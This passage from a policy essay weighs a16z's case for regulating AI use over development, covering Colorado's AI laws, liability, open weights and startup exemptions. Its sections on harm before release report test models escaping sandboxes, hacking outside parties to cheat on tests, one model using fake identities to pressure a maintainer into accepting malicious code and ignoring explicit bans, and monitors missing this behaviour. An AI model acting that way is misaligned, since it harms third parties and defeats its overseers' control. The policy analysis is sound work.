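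However, the best evidence that regulation hurts small companies does not favor rules on use, because it comes largely from laws that apply to ordinary products and the businesses that use them. The GDPR and California's privacy law regulate what companies do with personal data. The Commission's estimates concern systems that the AI Act covers because of their intended use, and they predate the act's duties on general-purpose models.

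The state frontier laws, by contrast, impose no direct compliance cost on a company below their compute thresholds, apart from the time it takes to check that it is exempt. To use the fixed-cost argument successfully against these laws, Perault would also have to show that their exemptions won't protect startups, either because startups will cross the thresholds or because legislatures will lower them.

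### Whether a testing rule protects anyone

Perault argues that a duty to test a model doesn't directly protect consumers, because it doesn't change a fraudster's guilt. He is right about the guilt, but a safeguard that stops a model from helping with a crime can prevent an injury that prosecution could only punish afterward. Crash standards likewise don't change a drunk driver's liability, but they still save people in the other car.

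Penalties also protect people indirectly by deterring those who expect to be caught. Deterrence works best on identifiable companies with something to lose, and works badly on anonymous swindlers or when a catastrophe would cause more damage than any defendant could pay for.

Duties on developers can even help small deployers. An employer with thirty staff can't explain why a screening tool rejected someone unless the vendor tells it how the tool works. A rule that makes the vendor write this down once can save hundreds of customers from having to find out themselves. This doesn't prove that a particular testing rule is worth its cost, but it does mean that Perault needs evidence about how well each rule works. The fact that criminals remain liable doesn't provide that evidence.

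### Colorado's experiment with a rule on use

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, is an example of a rule on use. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It had no compute threshold because it applied to systems based on the decisions they helped make, regardless of how capable the model was.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had done so if it ran a risk-management program, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year. To qualify, it also had to tell people when a system helped make a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. If it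 discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Developers had their own list of steps, including giving deployers the documents they needed for impact assessments.

Vote Smart's *SB 24-205* summarizes exceptions for certain deployers with fewer than 50 employees. These exceptions did not help a seven-person startup that built and sold a screening tool, because such a startup was a developer.

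#### The objections

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations." In his letter, quoted by DLA Piper (2024), he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent and created a complex compliance regime with only narrow exceptions. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association opposed the act, thought its definition of AI could cover all software, and feared that people would appeal any decision they disliked. The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, with more than 1,400 members, also opposed the act. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), business groups opposed it too and named AI startups among the companies it would harm. A coalition letter published by TechFreedom (2025) warned of recurring paperwork for routine tools, especially at small and mid-sized businesses.

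Workday, a large seller of hiring software, congratulated Polis on the act. This fits Perault's fourth premise, since a company of that size can absorb costs that its smaller rivals can't. Consumer advocates were unhappy with the small-business exemption, which Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the Sun was "way too broad."

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with the startups on several points. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told a state Senate committee that impact assessments can be costly and that many deployers were unprepared for them. He also expected policing so many organizations to create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose their use of AI. Any assessments would fall on developers whose products had foreseeable discriminatory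 uses, with an exemption for startups, such as those that had raised no more than $10 million, earned no more than $5 million and existed for no more than five years. This is nearly the opposite of Perault's advice, because Weiser, having considered how a rule on use would work, wanted to move its heaviest duty from the many companies that use AI to the fewer that build it.

The bill he was discussing failed. Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder psychologist and startup founder who developed an AI platform called Minerva, had welcomed its "clearer carve-outs for a startup the size of ours," in remarks republished by Rocky Mountain Voice. She wanted an exemption from a rule on how AI is used, just as other founders want exemptions from rules on how it is developed.

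#### Two delays and a replacement

The act never took effect as written. Legislators tried again to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025. According to Mondaq, one bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the technology industry fell apart overnight. Representative Brianna Titone blamed big technology companies that "do not want any liability." The legislature instead delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

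xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department intervened, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* recounts. On April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Within three weeks the legislature had repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

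The replacement is much lighter. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining duties, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, are mostly notice and documentation. A deployer must tell people when it uses an automated system in a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. Developers must explain a system's intended uses, training data and known limits to deployers. Both must keep records for three years.

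But Colorado's new law has no exemption for small companies, and it also applies to nonprofits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts the law with California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day. Those rules exempt a business if its revenue is below about $28 million, it handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and it earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

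Suppose a seven-person company in Denver adapts a frontier model into a résumé-ranking tool and sells it to a hospital chain. The startup is the developer of a covered system, so it must write the documentation, announce important updates and keep the records. The hospital must notify applicants and arrange the reviews. The company that trained the frontier model owes no documentation for this use unless it marketed, configured or licensed the model for such decisions. Under the state frontier laws, which regulate development, the frontier developer has the duties and the startup has none.

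How much the Colorado law will cost is still unclear. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports officials' estimates that the 2024 act would cost the state government between $2.5 million and $6 million a year, but these are little help in estimating a private company's costs. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what the draft rules would cost businesses.

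His letter shows how rules can expand a short statute. The draft rules would require a deployer to name each source of personal data, down to individual data brokers, schools and employers. If others held relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to list them. The rules would also presume that a system had influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it, so a manager who had reached the same view independently would have to prove it. The Chamber wants twelve months to prepare and duties closer to the text of the statute. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules. Large companies can afford to argue over these details, but a startup may not learn of them until the final rules come out.

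### Penalties instead of paperwork

Perault would not accept Colorado's law as an example of what he wants. He also objects to making companies assess the downstream uses of their systems. At a conference of state officials, Pluribus News reported, he warned against risk-based rules aimed at models and asked for cost-benefit analysis instead. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, similarly faulted Colorado for regulating technology when it could have policed harm. Perault's position is therefore narrower than the phrase "regulate use" suggests. He favors penalties after harm, mostly under laws that apply to everyone, over paperwork for particular uses. (a16z's later federal roadmap, with its parental controls and suicide protocols, goes further than the essay.)

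This version is cheaper for startups than Colorado's, because a company that harms nobody has nothing to file. But penalties have fixed costs too. A startup with no lawyer has to work out whether its ranking tool breaks discrimination law, and may have to pay for a defense even if it wins. The new Colorado law no longer requires internal governance programs, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects companies to keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care, so some of the paperwork would remain as protection against lawsuits.

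Penalties can also be far too large for a small company. Colorado allows up to $20,000 per violation, and its consumer protection law can count each affected person separately, so 500 missing notices could in theory cost $10 million. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A hospital chain, for example, could not make its seven-person supplier pay for the chain's own discrimination.

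a16z presents it as a virtue of rules on use that they hold every company accountable regardless of size. The civil-rights laws that Perault wants to see enforced don't quite work that way. Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination, exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees. For intentional discrimination it caps compensatory and punitive damages at $50,000 per plaintiff for employers with up to 100 employees, and at $300,000 for those with more than 500. When Congress wanted a rule on use to spare small companies, it wrote in thresholds.

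## The objection that rules on use leave frontier development unchecked

In arguing for penalties, Perault assumes that the harm worth regulating begins when somebody uses a finished model. His critics think this is often false of frontier models. They argue that a model can hurt people before its release, that no penalty can compensate for a large enough disaster, that a developer cannot recall weights it has published, and that only the developer knows enough to foresee the harm. These objections differ in strength, and each has a serious reply.

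### Harm before release

A model can do damage without any customer being involved, while it is still on the developer's servers. A thief may copy the weights, or the company's staff may use the model for dangerous work. The model may also act against outsiders in ways nobody intended when it is left to finish a long task unsupervised, which safety researchers call loss of control.

Loss of control was largely theoretical until the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and, without human direction, hacked another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a national security think tank, calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind.

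A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that one of its tests had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

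AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so no one could buy the model in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because the model did the same in some runs with the right instructions. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

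*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports AISI's follow-up experiments, all run in simulation. The researchers first replayed the incident from just before the attack, each time editing the model's summary of its own progress to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although by then, when asked directly, it usually described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

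They then gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rates were 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 percent or less for the other four. The ranking is hard to interpret. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might act differently against real targets. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they recognized much more often that the challenge was a test of their conduct.

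The replay experiment is more useful for the dispute over regulation. When the operator clearly prohibited the attack, it occurred in 12 percent of runs instead of all of them. This supports the view that whoever runs a model can prevent much of the harm. But the prohibition did not stop every attack, and only the developer can change how the model was trained. The researchers suspect that training favored finishing the task over respecting its limits, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

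Theft raises a different question, which is what a thief would get. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new network took five months to build, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results:

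| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

No one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warns that the results do not reflect public use. But testing without safeguards roughly matches the conditions of theft and internal use that the objection is about, because a thief with the weights would not run OpenAI's filters, and OpenAI's own engineers could turn them off. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before its release, so this ability existed inside the company before any customer could misuse it.

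Defenders of rules on use can reply that "unchecked" is too strong, because existing law already covers much of what happens before a model's release. Stealing a company's model weights is a crime. A developer that runs its own model is a user, and a company hacked by that model could sue the developer for negligence.

But these laws work poorly when nobody meant any harm and no damage was done. Computer-crime statutes generally require intent, and nobody at AISI intended an attack on an open-source project. A negligence suit requires damage, and AISI found none. Laws on use would have had little effect until a later attempt succeeded. A duty on developers can apply to near misses and to poor security before a theft. Such a duty would not necessarily have prevented AISI's incident, though, because AISI was running the test and had not trained the model.

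### When nobody can pay for the damage

Penalties deter people who expect to pay them. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1986 that a company that cannot lose more than it owns has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $2 million would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000. The expected damage is the probability times the loss, and the developer's expected liability is the probability times what it can pay.

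| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to everyone | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Expected liability of a developer worth $5 billion | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Expected liability of a developer worth $50 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |

The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $9 million in expected damage for $2 million. The rich developer buys it, but the small one does not, because it would spend $2 million to save $450,000. A larger penalty would not change that decision, since the small developer cannot pay the existing one. With these numbers, a developer needs about $222 million to lose before the safeguard saves it as much as it costs.

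Larger companies can pose this problem too. Like the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. Yet a developer can enter the bill's second tier with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, if it has also spent $1 billion on AI. Much of that $1 billion will have gone on computing and salaries, so it would not be available to compensate victims.

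The example complicates the claim that penalties are the best rules for startups. Penalties cost a small company less partly because it has less to lose, which also makes them deter it less. This weaker deterrence matters a great deal if the company's model could help someone shut down a hospital network, though it hardly matters if its software can cause only modest losses.

Punishing misuse is also less effective when the police are unlikely to find the wrongdoer. If an attacker stands to gain $100,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, the penalty has to be as bad for them as losing about $10 million to make the crime not worthwhile. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it does little to deter someone in a country that will not extradite. If such a person obtained a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the $168 cost of a median run would be no obstacle either.

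One answer is to sue the developer, who is easier to find than an anonymous attacker and usually has more money. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, took roughly this view in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down. He objected to their seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to their seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them.

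Sacks's preference for liability has advantages. A court can examine what went wrong after the fact, whereas a regulator has to predict it. A careful startup doesn't have to file an application and wait for approval. Liability is also tougher on developers than Perault's proposal, since it covers decisions made in training. The European Union relies on liability too. From December 9, 2026, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

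Strict liability makes a suit easier to win, but it does not solve the problem in the table, because the developer worth $50 million still cannot pay $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could help by giving the small developer a good reason to buy the safeguard. An insurer covering the full amount would charge at least $10 million without it and perhaps $1 million with it. But a duty to insure before release is a rule on development, and an expensive one for a startup. The insurer would also need to know whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so there would again be a demand for testing.

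Product liability therefore answers this objection well for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as injuries to individual users, but badly for the catastrophes the frontier laws are aimed at.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and in AISI's tests the safeguards in recent open-weight models posed little obstacle. A penalty for misuse still applies to anyone who attacks a bank with such a model, but it does not take the other copies out of circulation.

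Developers can therefore do most to limit an open-weight model's abilities before they publish it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, tried this in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5 percent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks.

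A choice made in training reduced a dangerous ability, which no penalty on users could have done, but the reduction was small. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and Moonshot did not want to make its model worse at programming. A law requiring developers to filter their training data might well produce equally modest results.

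The usual reply is that capable open-weight models already exist abroad, where American law has little power over their developers. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing weights, criminals could download Chinese models, and so could American startups that want a cheap model to build on. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models, and they do not always get as far.

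The strength of this reply depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, although AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

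The reply is convincing for an American model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, because forbidding its release would inconvenience startups and leave criminals almost as well equipped as before. The reply is much weaker for a frontier model, because publishing its weights would deprive defenders of months to prepare, even if foreign developers eventually caught up.

#### The argument from marginal risk

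a16z's insistence on marginal risk is a general form of the same reply. Its federal roadmap grants that AI lets people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure. But a16z goes on to argue that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. That does not follow. Both sides can improve while one improves more, and it also matters who gets the new ability first. Developers can give a closed model to defenders before anyone else. With published weights, everyone gets it on the same day.

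Marginal risk is still a sensible test, but people who use the phrase may be comparing models against different baselines. The FRONTIER Act excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). So a developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a Chinese model gives them too. a16z instead compares new models with existing tools, which would presumably include the Chinese model.

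Each baseline has a drawback. If existing models count, every release can look harmless next to the one before, even when ten releases together add a lot of risk. If they don't count, the law may burden an American company over information that anyone could get elsewhere for free. a16z's baseline is better for estimating what one restriction would achieve, while the bill's is better for tracking how much the whole field has changed.

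Sometimes the choice of comparison makes no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run that finished. That is a large increase even compared with the same developer's earlier model, and testing revealed it. Lawmakers who want to regulate by marginal risk have to pay for such tests or require developers to.

#### The case for resilience

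If dangerous abilities will spread whatever Congress does, preparing for them may be more useful than trying to stop them at the source. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They want institutions to reform in the meantime.

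AISI's incident supports them in one respect. Ordinary caution stopped the worst outcomes. The maintainer spotted the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted a file opened it in an isolated environment. Neither needed to know which model was involved or who had trained it. The same caution protects against stolen models, foreign models and human criminals.

AISI itself is more worried, because it found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable model. Resilience also takes time, since a hospital that has to replace its old software needs a budget and some warning. Rules on development can provide that warning by requiring tests and incident reports, so the case for spending more on defense doesn't justify letting developers withhold this information.

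### What only developers know

A user sees a model's answers, while the developer also has the training data, the results of its internal tests and the records of what went wrong in them. Officials who rely on penalties will usually learn about a danger after it has hurt someone. Supporters of duties on developers argue that these duties could help officials learn about it sooner.

Anthropic's own search for incidents shows how much of this information outsiders cannot see. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent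 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, and that the company found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material in August for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

No regulator could have made that search without the company's help. But the January incident is also a problem for the objection, because for about seven months Anthropic did not know about it either. To reveal it sooner, a law would have had to require developers to look for incidents, not just report the ones they knew of.

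Monitoring may not be enough to catch dangerous behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor for reviewing past sessions would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem justified. AISI (2026) thinks the problem also matters outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

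However, companies have revealed a lot without being forced to. Anthropic published its four incidents and gave AISI access to its model with the filters off. OpenAI announced signs that its models might be reaching its own "Critical" level for hacking, and gave transparency as its reason. A model reaches that level if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's silence over the RubyGems incident suggests that legal duties do not always produce reports. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over documents.

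Voluntary disclosure has worked better than a skeptic might have predicted in 2025, but it reveals most about the companies that choose to disclose. If a less scrupulous developer had found the same four incidents and said nothing, officials would have had no way to tell it from one that had found no incidents. A lawsuit would not necessarily help, because someone has to know about an injury before suing over it.

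### What a16z's roadmap accepts and omits

a16z has moved some way toward its critics since Perault's essay. Its federal roadmap suggests that Congress could direct a technical government office to identify, test and benchmark AI capabilities that bear on national security. The examples it gives are the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the ability to evade human control. The office would consult independent experts and develop procedures for assessing risk. This is a considerable concession, because such tests examine what a model can do before anyone has done anything wrong with it.

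To improve resilience, the roadmap would also relax antitrust law enough to let AI companies tell each other about attempts to use their models for cybercrime. It would change the validation rules that, in a16z's view, keep banks from adopting AI defenses, and have the government buy such defenses for itself. The antitrust proposal is compatible with Sacks's complaint about antitrust, which was about companies agreeing to slow down together.

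a16z calls the testing proposal "one option" and does not say whether developers would have to submit their models, whether the tests would come before release, or what would happen after an alarming result. If submission is voluntary, the proposal adds money and a legal mandate to the early access that companies can already offer the government under the June 2026 executive order. If the tests come after a developer has published the weights, the results can be used to warn defenders, but it is too late to prevent the release.

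The other concession is the short disclosure for base models, which a16z compares to a nutrition label. The label would list the model's maker, dates, purpose, supported kinds of input and output, languages, and terms of service or license. No company would have to reveal its weights or trade secrets, and a startup could perhaps fill out the label in an afternoon. It resembles the transparency report that Illinois will require with every new frontier model. But a16z designed the label to help customers choose a product, and nothing on it concerns danger. GPT-6 Astra's label, for example, would not cover the model's ability to break into a hardened network.

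The roadmap omits four things that most of the frontier bills contain in some form. One is a published safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to write, publish and follow a document explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights from theft. This requirement addresses the danger of harm before release, which a16z's disclosure does not cover.

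a16z's roadmap also omits incident reporting. Suppose a developer finds that a model it is still testing broke into a supplier's payroll system but took nothing. The roadmap would not require the developer to tell the government. The FRONTIER Act probably would, because it counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. However, the bill does not define "loss of control." AISI's incident would be a harder case, because an outside tester was running the model and the person the model tried to deceive did not work for the developer.

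The roadmap also doesn't call for audits. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Whether audits are worth their cost depends on who may perform them. Anthropic's leaked draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Such audits would add paperwork without much protection, and a16z would be right to leave them out.

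The last omission is emergency powers. Suppose the federal office that a16z proposes found that an unreleased model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did, and the developer planned to publish the weights the following week. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release if the danger counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the roadmap, officials could try to persuade the company to wait or try to stretch another law to cover the release, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

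## Who counts as Little Tech, and what an exemption is for

The FRONTIER Act requires safety frameworks and yearly audits only from large developers, and a16z opposes frontier laws partly because it expects them to cover small developers too. Both positions depend on what counts as a small company. a16z uses the term "Little Tech," which it popularized but did not invent.

### Where the name comes from

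In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a political manifesto published on July 5, 2024, a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), call Little Tech "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents." They argue that bad government policy has become the greatest threat to startups, and they promise to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone.

Other people were already using the term. A month earlier, in *Why YC went to DC*, Garry Tan (2024), who runs Y Combinator, had described himself as the voice of little tech. Y Combinator funds hundreds of new startups a year. In early 2022, *How little tech is turning the tide* (Locklear, 2022) had applied the term to a group of companies that included DuckDuckGo, Mozilla and Sonos. Sonos already had more than $1 billion in yearly sales, so it was small only compared with Google and Amazon.

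Those companies wanted more regulation. They backed a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and Tan asked for similar measures in 2024, along with a ban on noncompete agreements. a16z's manifesto also criticizes incumbents, but most of its complaints are about government, including that regulators stop big companies from buying startups. The two investors have still lobbied together. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reports that they launched the American Innovators Network that April to represent startups in Washington and the states.

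Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, gave a working definition of Little Tech as startups, entrepreneurs and "the smaller builders" in a September 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. He contrasted five people in a garage with a trillion-dollar company, which doesn't show where between the two Little Tech ends. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* notes that the term has no strict definition, and asks whether a startup is still little once a16z has invested in it.

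a16z's own statements put the boundary in very different places. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, thought that even a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion in revenue would probably separate Little Tech from larger companies. When they wrote that, OpenAI and Anthropic were both far below $100 billion. Later that year, though, Perault grouped both with Google and Microsoft as the large companies that startups have to compete with.

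### Small in what sense

Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, describes startups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. He separately mentions small teams of PhD students who raise more than $100 million. One company could fit both descriptions. The table compares such a company with the contract-review startup described earlier and two other cases.

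| Company | Staff | Revenue | Money to spend | Risk from its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-review startup | 12 | Small | Small | Low |
| Research team | 7 | None | $100 million | Possibly high |
| Fast-growing software seller | Tens | $500 million, annualized | Large | Depends on what it trains |
| Lab without a product | Few | None | Billions | Possibly very high |

The research team has few staff and no revenue, but it has more cash than most established businesses. Much of that cash may already be committed to computing. In its introduction to an interview with two a16z partners, the AI engineering podcast Latent Space calls today's funding rounds "compute contracts in disguise." But the $350,000 compliance bill that equaled a quarter of the seven-person payroll in the earlier example is only 0.35 percent of $100 million. Appenzeller's complaint about time is more convincing.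 Nobody on the team knows how to write an impact report, and he describes the market as a foot race that the fastest company wins.

The software seller is a real company that a16z does not name. It reached $500 million in annualized revenue (recent sales of about $42 million a month, projected over a year) about 15 months after it began selling its product. According to a16z's notes, California's SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google and Meta. That is true only if it has also trained a model above the law's compute threshold, not if it merely sells a product built on another developer's model. The company is small only in headcount, and Perault concedes that lawmakers could fairly expect it to employ a general counsel.

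Safe Superintelligence is a lab without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and investors valued it at about $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released anything. ChainCatcher lists it among a16z's investments that year. Such a lab has no revenue until it sells something, so a revenue threshold would exempt it even if its unreleased model were the most capable in the world.

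Risk doesn't reliably rise with any of these measures. Appenzeller argues that it doesn't rise with model size either, because a developer can fine-tune a small model on one subject, such as rockets, until the model is fairly good at it. This is a fair objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but it doesn't support exempting small companies, because a startup can afford to build a cheap, narrow model that may be dangerous.

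Appenzeller also doubted in 2025 that there was much danger to find. He said models could work alone for a few hours at most, on very simple tasks, and that a clear answer from a model usually meant the information was already on the internet. The first claim is out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardened network. The second is hard to reconcile with that result, because AISI had not planted a way in that anyone could look up.

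### One number, two purposes

Perault says lawmakers often tell him they never meant to cover startups and ask him how to exempt them. He and Appenzeller therefore judge a threshold by whether it spares startups, and they conclude that many fail in their "primary objective."

But not every threshold they criticize is mainly meant to spare startups. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to identify dangerous models, and being trained by a small team does not make a model safer.

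Much of the dispute comes from mixing up these two purposes. A threshold meant to find dangerous models fails if it misses them or catches many harmless ones, while one meant to spare companies that can't afford compliance fails if it catches those companies or exempts others that could easily pay. Critics of compute thresholds often show that a threshold could catch a poor company, but this is little evidence of whether it finds dangerous models. Some defenders make the opposite mistake by assuming that a threshold chosen to find dangerous models will also protect startups.

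A threshold based on a single number can't both exempt small companies and separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a seven-person lab and Google train identical models. Any number that describes the model, such as its training compute, is the same for both, so a threshold based on it can't exempt the lab without also exempting Google. A number that describes the company, such as revenue, is the same for Google's frontier model and its spam filter, so it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The economist Jan Tinbergen made the general point in 1952 that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has goals.

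The three state frontier laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models they cover, and a revenue threshold to determine which developers have the more expensive duties. Objections to how the laws distinguish startups from larger companies therefore apply to the revenue threshold, not the compute threshold.

The next table separates the size of the company from the risk of its model.

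| | Low-risk model | High-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| **Small firm** | A twelve-person startup fine-tunes a model to review leases. Both sides would exempt it. | A seven-person lab trains a model that can break into a hardened network. a16z would spare it the heavier duties, and its opponents would not. |
| **Large firm** | A supermarket chain trains a model to forecast demand. Neither side wants frontier duties for it. | Google trains a frontier model. a16z would prefer no such duties on anyone, but agrees that Google could bear them. |

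The dispute over exemptions is about small firms with high-risk models. The two purposes of an exemption conflict for these firms, because the model's danger is a reason to cover them and their lack of staff is a reason to exempt them. a16z and its opponents also disagree about Google, but only over whether to regulate development at all.

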